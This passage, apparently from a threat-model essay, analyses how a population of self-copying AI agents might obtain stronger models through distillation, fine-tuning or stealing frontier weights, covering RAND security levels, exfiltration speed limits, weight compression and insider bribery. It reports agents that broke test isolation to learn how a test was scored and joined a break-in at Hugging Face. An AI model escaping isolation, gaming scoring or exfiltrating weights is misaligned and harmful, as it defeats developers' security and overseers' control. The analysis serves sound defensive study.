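Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 48 TB, which would fill 600 H100s before training could begin. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a way around most of this in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Their method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. For a grid of weights W with d rows and k columns, the new weights are

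W′ = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 16. If d and k are both 8,000, W contains 64 million numbers, while B and A together contain 256,000. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed for training to about a third. Later versions also compress the frozen weights, so a population might be able to fine-tune Kimi on a few dozen chips instead of 600.

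*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on the modest datasets typical of post-training, but fell behind once a dataset was too large for the adapter. Adapters should therefore be good enough for teaching a model a particular kind of work, but less suitable for teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

### Learning from a stronger model

The simplest form of distillation is fine-tuning a weaker model, the *student*, on answers written by a stronger model, the *teacher*. Training makes the student more likely to produce those answers. This method requires only text from the teacher.

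Someone who can run the teacher can also use its probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "large", a 25% chance of being "big" and a 5% chance of being something else. A written answer shows only the word that the teacher happened to pick, whereas the probabilities show that "big" would have been nearly as good. The student then learns by reducing the difference between the two sets of probabilities,

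D = Σᵥ P(v) × log[P(v) ÷ Q(v)]

where P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and Q(v) is the student's. If the student gives the three options 50%, 25% and 25%, D is about 0.155. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) shows how much information these probabilities can carry. The researchers trained a student to recognise handwritten digits without showing it any 3s. After a small correction, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated which of those images looked somewhat like a 3.

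Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't give customers the full next-token probabilities. A population of agents would get them by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines. Distilling from these probabilities is simplest when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens.

### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a teacher, provided that a program can check the answers. In a method that DeepSeek popularised, the model writes a group of answers to one question. The program gives each answer a score r, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the training compares it with the others:

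A = (r − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right, A is about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one.

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem in 1% of tries has a 7.7% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.08%. Someone therefore has to find problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

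### The price of 800,000 answers

Suppose a population buys 800,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. That price is halfway between Kimi K3.1 Pro's $10 and the $20 for Claude Opus 5.5 that Willison's comparison implies. The answers contain 3.2 billion tokens and cost $48,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of them twice takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

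or about 850 H100-hours. That is four and a half days on one server, at a cost of about $2,500.

A hundred copies earning $4 an hour, as in the earlier example, would each have 65 cents an hour left after rent, and together they could save the whole sum in just over a month. Training the student costs so little because someone else paid for its pre-training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model of this size, on 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost $7 million at current rents.

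A real project would cost more, since many answers are wrong or useless. If one in four passed the checks, the population would pay $192,000 for 800,000 good ones. It could spend less by running an open-weight teacher itself. DeepSeek reported that creating a dataset of about this size took 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $15,000 at $2.95 an hour.

### DeepSeek's comparison

DeepSeek made that dataset for what is still one of the clearest tests of distillation, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The team fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. They also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement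 learning instead.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

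Distillation alone clearly beat reinforcement learning on the 32B base. A likely reason is that R1, with 671 billion parameters, had already found good ways of reasoning that the smaller model would rarely find by itself. But the student scored lower than its teacher, R1, on all three tests.

The comparison leaves out the cost of producing the teacher. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its V3 base model into R1 at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour, on top of the $5.6 million for V3. At $2.95 an hour, the same 147,000 chip-hours would cost about $434,000. So a population with a few million dollars could afford even reinforcement learning on a large downloaded model, if it gets the method right early on.

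### Newer results

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that a student model may need far fewer examples. They chose 1,000 difficult questions, collected reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on it for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, this cost about $20. The model's score on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when they made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so they probably got it to use mathematics it had already learned in pre-training.

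Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using an 8B student that had already learned from a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours, or about $5,300 at H100 rental prices. The method needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, so it suits a population of agents with an open-weight teacher.

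Post-training also helps the largest models. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the extra training narrowed the gap by about a month even though closed models were also improving. However, Moonshot, which did that work, is an experienced company, and Anthropic alleges that it had been learning from Claude.

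### The distillation disputes of 2026

Closed developers' terms of service forbid this kind of copying. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

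The numbers in the company's September threat report were much larger. Anthropic (2026) gave totals for five companies, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
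| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of answers in the worked example. At 4,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, those answers would have cost about $9 million. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training.

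Three American security agencies made similar accusations in September against six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much ability the companies gained from them. The counts all come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports restricting chip sales to them. The companies also employ skilled researchers and pre-train their own large models. DeepSeek's 32B experiment is better evidence of what distillation alone can do, because the team kept the base model the same and changed only the training.

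Anthropic has responded by looking for unusual patterns of use, tracing groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, and sometimes requiring customers to prove their identity. Claude also now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests newer methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. In July, Uren had doubted that the United States could stop the practice (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

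Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99% would still leave 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as in the worked example. For a project that needs only a few hundred thousand answers, missing reasoning and identity checks may therefore be bigger obstacles than limits on volume.

Stronger defences on one model can also push distillers towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up copying the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. A population of agents could more easily use Kimi K3.1 Pro as its teacher, paying only for computing. By Raschka's measure, defences around closed models would then deny it only about the last three months of general progress, and perhaps the last six in cybersecurity.

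### How far the base model limits the result

Fine-tuning builds on what the base model has already learned, and small models have learned less. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition maths, but it scored far lower than GPT-4o in science, not much above the 25% expected from random guessing. Training a model to reason step by step can't make up for facts it never learned or has no room to store.

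Reinforcement learning may be limited in a similar way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but with many tries, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. In those tests, training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce occasionally.

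The Qwen3 comparison fits this. With 64 tries per question, the 8B student solved 90% of the AIME questions at first, 80% after reinforcement learning, and 93% after on-policy distillation instead. The test has only 30 questions, so the drop is only three questions. But a teacher would plausibly help more than reinforcement learning, because it can demonstrate solutions that the student would almost never find.

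Longer training on more varied problems can sometimes overcome this limit. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model this way, and it solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Developers with plenty of chips can train on that scale more easily than a population of agents could.

### Gains that stay narrow

A student model can also seem more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but gained little on tasks the examples didn't cover, and sometimes got more facts wrong. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding examples.

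Distillation now seems to generalise better than that. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the examples contain little about either. The 2023 students mostly copied short conversational answers, whereas recent ones copy long chains of reasoning and start from much better base models. Ways of working through problems carry over to other subjects more often than facts do. If Anthropic is right, a population could collect ordinary coding and maths answers and still end up with a model that is more dangerous in other areas.

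It is less clear that such a model would be better at running a business or managing human helpers for months, because no program can quickly check whether an agent has done these things well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A population could try using its income as feedback, by rewarding whatever its copies did before a client paid them. But clients respond slowly, and weak agents would rarely succeed. If an agent completes 2.5% of freelance jobs acceptably, as the best one did in late 2025, 82% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success.

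### Why students rarely overtake their teachers

Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs a stronger teacher, which follows from the formula for D. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, including the teacher's mistakes, further training doesn't change the student. In practice, a smaller student stops improving well before it matches the teacher, as DeepSeek's did.

If a program can check the answers, a student model can become more reliable than its teacher by learning only from the correct ones. For example, a teacher that solves a problem in 60% of tries can produce a student that solves it more often. This doesn't help with problems that the teacher never solves.

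Copying many imperfect teachers can also cancel out some of their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and the model played at about 1,500. Different players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move any one player would choose. The effect disappeared with games by players rated up to 1,500, whose mistakes may have been less varied. By the same reasoning, a population of agents might gain from combining several open-weight teachers, but probably less if those teachers had all learned from the same few American models.

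In the remaining exception, the student starts out more capable than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which is four years older than GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed roughly like GPT-3.5, far above its teacher but below what it could do when trained on correct answers. The extra ability came from GPT-4's pre-training. A population of agents can't afford to do that pre-training, so it would have to download or steal a model that has already been through it.

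Developers also keep replacing the models used as teachers with newer ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A population of agents could switch just as quickly and train a new 32B student in under a week, but each student would still learn from a model that its developer had already finished. To surpass the best closed models, the population would need much larger-scale reinforcement learning or a better base model, and a better base model would again involve the cost of pre-training.

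## Stealing frontier weights compared with training from scratch

A population of agents that can't pay for pre-training could try to steal a finished model instead. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

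The table compares a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, at the prices worked out earlier, with stealing and running a large model with 10 TB of weights.

| | Training from scratch | Stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $205 million for the final run, plus experiments | $4.1 million a year to run the model, plus the cost of the theft |
| Hardware | 29,000 H100s for 100 days | 160 H100s for as long as the model runs |
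| Time | 100 days, plus preparation | hours to years, depending on how fast data can leave the developer |
| Skill | research and large-scale engineering | getting past a leading company's defences |
| Visibility | 40 MW and five repairs a day | 0.2 MW and a repair every five weeks, but possibly a police search |
| How long the gain lasts | probably behind from the start, but the population could train a successor | level with the stolen model on the first day, then further behind each month |

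Stealing a frontier model's weights is far cheaper than training one from scratch. About 730 copies earning $4 an hour, as in the earlier example, could pay for the stolen model's hardware out of their surplus, while 36,000 would have to save for a year to afford the training run. A population with a modest income and a few helpers could therefore take this route, but the hard part would be getting the weights.

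### The hardware for a stolen model

The figure of 160 chips comes from a rough calculation in a forum discussion about self-copying agents. It assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, on 20 servers of eight H100s. Together the chips have 12.8 TB of memory. The weights take up 10 TB, which leaves 2.8 TB for the text the model is working on. Renting the servers at $2.95 an hour per chip would cost about $472 an hour, and buying them at $40,000 a chip would cost $6.4 million.

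The servers don't need the very fast connections that training does. Each holds a twentieth of the model's layers and passes its result for each token to the next server. In the forum example, that result is about 33 kilobytes, so a link of 1 GB a second could carry some 30,000 tokens a second. The calculation halves this to 15,000 to allow for delays. It also assumes that the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token, so each server performs

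(2 × 10¹³) ÷ (4 × 20) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token,

or 3.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. That is about 24% of the peak speed of eight H100s, so an ordinary data-centre network would be good enough.

Spreading the servers across many homes would make them much slower. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry only about 380 tokens a second. If each of the 19 hops between servers took 50 milliseconds, an agent would wait about a second for each token and about eight minutes for a 500-token step.

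Even in one building, the stolen model would cost about $8.70 per million tokens to use at 15,000 tokens a second, only slightly less than the $10 that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stealing a model therefore makes sense only if it can do things that Kimi can't.

The comparison with 29,000 chips probably understates the advantage of theft. A model that uses 2.5 trillion parameters per token could be trained on only 6.7 trillion tokens with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. A well-trained model of that size would have cost its developer much more than $205 million. Many frontier models may also be smaller than 10 TB, and a 1 TB model would fit on two servers that rent for about $410,000 a year.

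### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system could probably stop. It suggested measures for each level. From SL3 upwards, these include several independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
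|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | not specified |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | not specified |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested.

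RAND did not design its security levels with populations of AI agents in mind, but the closest match is probably a well-organised criminal group, the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop. Weak agents would lack the secret tools and years of preparation that intelligence agencies have, but they could work around the clock and pay people inside a company to help.

### The levels developers have reached

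There is no public information on which developers have reached SL3, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offers only a personal estimate. The speaker also says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights; under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights should be stored only on servers.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave one of the fuller public descriptions of how a developer protects its weights. It announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly the range SL3 covers. Anthropic did not claim a RAND level, and it wrote in its full report that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

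Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels, from SL2 to SL4. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), it doesn't specify the security measures, because the company expects them to change a great deal. Outsiders therefore have little to check.

The highest security level is still being drafted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a standard that would turn RAND's idea of that level into requirements for AI data centres.

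A breach in April 2026 showed that a company's contractors can be a weak point too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, on the day its limited release began. Using a model is very different from holding its weights, because a company can close an account but cannot recall a copied file.

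### Why limits on outgoing data matter

The size of the weights helps the defenders. If a model takes up M bytes and data can leave at R bits a second, copying the whole model out takes

t = 8 × M ÷ R seconds.

| Speed limit | 1 TB model | 10 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 93 days |
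| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.5 years |

A theft at the fastest speed could be over before anyone had looked into the first alert, while one at the slowest would give security staff months to notice it.

Text takes up so little space that even a limit as low as 1 megabit a second can be workable. The 20 servers in the forum example would write 15,000 tokens a second, which is half a megabit a second at about four bytes per token. Pictures, sound and video need far more bandwidth. A developer with thousands of servers would also have to limit their combined traffic.

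RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic included a preliminary version in its 2025 controls. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker already deep in its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

The benefit of a slower transfer depends on how closely someone is watching. If defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability

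(1 − p)^T.

If p is 1%, a transfer lasting 9.3 days succeeds 91% of the time, and one lasting 93 days succeeds 39% of the time. One lasting two and a half years has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of succeeding. If nobody is watching, p is zero and the limit only delays the thief.

This formula comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink weights 16-fold or more with little loss of ability, which would cut a 93-day transfer to under six days, although their main tests used small models. A developer should therefore set its transfer limits for a file much smaller than the one it stores. Of the defences they tested, they favour a hidden mark in the weights that is easy to add and lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The mark could help prove that a seized server held stolen weights, but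 investigators would need another way to find the server.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how to stop a thief from hiding a model's weights inside its ordinary answers. In their scheme, a separate trusted machine checks whether the model would have produced each answer. They estimate that this could increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth much.

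*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) later found that this kind of check missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing 1 TB of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But a password is only a few dozen bytes, so these checks can't stop small secrets from leaking, and a stolen password might give faster access to the weights.

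### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best public evidence of what large numbers of agents can do against real defences. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another during a security test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI reports that the agents took login details, limited internal data, four private code repositories and private files from another security test, but does not list any model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

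The largest stolen file that OpenAI mentions was 731 MB. A 10 TB model is almost 14,000 times as big, so the incident doesn't show that agents could have moved a frontier model out of a data centre. Even under a limit of 1 megabit a second, the 731 MB file would have taken about an hour and 40 minutes to transfer.

Later that month, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. This is more worrying for the security of weights because it happened inside a frontier developer. But those agents were already running on OpenAI's machines, with many of the usual safeguards switched off for the test, whereas a population of self-copying agents would have to start from outside.

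OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated and linked the activity to the test, but decided they didn't need to stop it. In the formula above, p is the chance that somebody notices a theft and then acts, which can be much lower than the chance of an alert.

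### Weak attackers against stronger defenders

Agents can be too weak to train a frontier model and still be good at breaking into computers. Training is out of reach mainly because it takes so many chips, which even a brilliant agent would need. A break-in takes much less computing, and it can succeed through a single mistake by the defender, whereas a training project has to get many things right.

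However, the agents in the July incident were not weak, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI considered even more capable. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a population of agents could download a model comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in early 2027. OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton predicts in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* that attackers will soon use such groups of agents on purpose.

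By then, the defenders will have better models too. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and it has added monitors that read its agents' reasoning. It believes those monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors wouldn't help in the same way against a population of agents running on somebody else's machines, because OpenAI couldn't read their reasoning. It would have to rely on signs such as unusual traffic and logins.

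Strong models also help only the defenders who are allowed to use them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The company had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2. A frontier developer can avoid this problem by running its own models without such safeguards, but its suppliers and contractors may not be able to.

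A defender who puts more of RAND's security layers in place could make theft much less likely. If each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, and the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. A population of agents that made 100 separate attempts would then have a 63% chance of at least one success against two layers, and a 1% chance against four.

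Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model would tend to try the same things. The layers could also fail together, for example if one employee can switch off both.

Recruiting an insider may be easier than attacking the software. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and some thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to a few dozen or fewer. A population of agents with a few million dollars could offer someone a very large bribe, but it would have to find that person without alerting anyone else and ask them to commit a much more serious crime than hosting a laptop.

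A population of weak agents probably couldn't steal weights from a developer that had really reached SL3 and was monitoring its systems with models better than the agents. But several companies have models near the frontier, and some share weights with cloud providers or other partners, so the agents could look for the target with the weakest defences.

### Weights that someone else steals

A population could also get a frontier model without defeating any defences itself, if another thief published or sold the weights. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, past leaks of models that were among the best of their time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed a customer's employee.

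This possibility makes the agents' own skill less important. Suppose ten criminal groups each have a 5% chance of stealing a frontier model in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A population of agents that had survived and saved some money would only need to be still running when a theft succeeded. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, most of the agents get their stronger model in much this way.

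A state that stole a model, however, would have good reasons to keep it secret. Criminals are more likely to want money, and *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is the right level for current models because criminals might steal the weights and then publish or spread them. Developers that reached SL3 would block many of the thieves most likely to supply weights to a population of self-copying agents, even if the most capable states could still get in.

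Someone selling weights might send a weaker model under a false name, though the population could test it before paying in full. A careful seller might offer only access over the internet, which would leave the population dependent on a criminal who could cut it off. Any buyer who got the files could resell them, so no buyer would have exclusive use of them for long.

If a thief published the weights, the effect would be much like the release of an unusually good open-weight model, except that the law would probably stop many defenders from using the stolen model.

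### Stealing the methods instead

A thief could also take a developer's knowledge of how to train models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this could happen and warns that such knowledge is harder to contain than weights. It is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it could leak in a brief conversation, which limits on outgoing data would do almost nothing to stop.

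Stolen methods would help a population much less than stolen weights. They could save it most of the extra cost of outdated methods, but it would still need $205 million and 29,000 H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Stealing methods is mainly useful to a company or state that already has a large cluster.

### How a stolen copy ages

Free models would soon catch up with a stolen one. Raschka found in December 2026 that they were 93 days behind the closed frontier. If that gap holds, a population that stole the best public model could expect an equally good free model in about three months, or in six to seven months for cybersecurity. At a speed limit of 1 megabit a second, stealing a 1 TB model would take 93 days, so the free model might arrive at the same time as the stolen one.

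Stealing a model that the developer has not yet released would give a longer lead. If h is the model's head start over public closed models, g is the gap between closed and open-weight models, and t is the time needed to copy the weights and get them running, the lead over free models lasts

h + g − t.

In a hypothetical example with a two-month head start, a three-month gap and a theft that takes ten days, the lead is nearly five months. If the theft takes three months instead, the lead is two months.

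A population could get a lot of work out of the stolen model in five months if the model complied with its requests. The model could write the 800,000 answers in the earlier distillation example in about two and a half days, for around $28,000 in rent, with no company monitoring the account. The population could use those answers to improve smaller models that run on a single chip. The smaller models would be weaker than the stolen one, but the population would still have them if police seized the 20 servers.

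Improving the stolen model itself would be much harder. Full fine-tuning of a 10-trillion-parameter model takes 160 TB of memory, which is the capacity of 2,000 H100s that would cost $80 million to buy. Training adapters would be cheaper but would suit only narrower improvements.

The population could instead steal a newer model. A developer that discovered the first theft would probably have fixed whatever made it possible, and other developers would be more careful too. The stolen model might be better at breaking in than the agents that stole it, but the developer would defend itself with that model's successors.

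## Whether weak agents could do the research and control the result

Getting a stronger model takes research as well as money and chips. Even agents that download or steal their starting model have to decide how to train it further, run experiments and interpret the results. Weak agents are worse at this than a developer's best models, but there could be hundreds of thousands of them. Whether their numbers can make up for their lower ability depends largely on how easily they can check one another's work.

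### When numbers help

If a program can recognise a correct answer, many attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, 10,000 copies trying independently will nearly always produce at least one correct answer. Adding copies doesn't help with a problem that no copy can ever solve, unless the agents can split it into smaller problems that they can solve.

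Many questions in AI research have no such program. Nobody can look up which of two experiments will be more informative, so the copies would have to rely on their own judgment and vote. If each copy picks the better experiment 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 101 copies will be right 98% of the time. But if each is right 45% of the time, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single copy.

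Copies of one model don't judge independently either. If ρ is the correlation between their judgements, n copies are worth roughly

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent opinions. With an invented correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about three. At 60% each, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, hardly better than one copy alone.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that societies of agents may achieve more than any single model could. They point out that earlier leaps in the history of life, such as multicellular bodies and human culture, were highly social. But copies of an agent differ much less than people do in what they know and what mistakes they make. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of experiments by Anthropic, reports that agents built on the same model tended to make the same key decisions. When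 the researchers split important information among the agents, groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all the information.

In AI research, a program can check whether new code runs faster or whether a model's score went up. It takes judgement to decide which experiment deserves a week on scarce chips, or whether a gain in a small run will last in a large one.

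### Large teams of agents

One of the most impressive achievements by a team of agents so far was on a task whose results can be checked. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

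*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the work took dozens of agents 11 days, with one researcher directing them. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researcher solved this by moving them to a platform that kept a map of which statements still needed proof.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without the special platform or a researcher steering them. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours. But Anthropic had given them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had proved. In both runs, the agents were formalising a theorem that Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995, so a proof already existed.

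A population could buy or generate this much text. The September team produced about 6 billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The November team used a third as many. Even the two million hijacked TV boxes in the earlier example could generate 6 billion tokens in about 32 hours.

The TV boxes would produce much worse text, though, and each copy would be very slow. In the November run, each agent wrote an average of 2 million tokens in just over a day. A copy running on TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second would need 59 days to write that many, and other copies could have to wait for its result.

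The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be closer to the necessary ability. The September agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score on Raschka's index. But that index doesn't measure how well dozens of copies work together, and Kimi needs several servers to run.

Another experiment tested whether coordination itself helps. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the study 冷眸 summarized, describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a shared forum. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with about 6.5 million.

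That makes coordination look about three times as efficient per flaw, but about half of the team's finds were in code that the separate agents had not been asked to search. 冷眸 reports that the cost per flaw was about the same in the parts that both groups searched. Coordination helped because the agents chose where to look and began to specialise. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common.

Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws, because each can examine a file without waiting for the others. When tasks depended on each other, adding agents did not necessarily help, and some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so strictly that they barely cooperated. Developing a model involves many tasks that depend on each other. For instance, changing the training data can alter which settings work best and what the model can later learn from reinforcement learning.

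### Agents doing AI research

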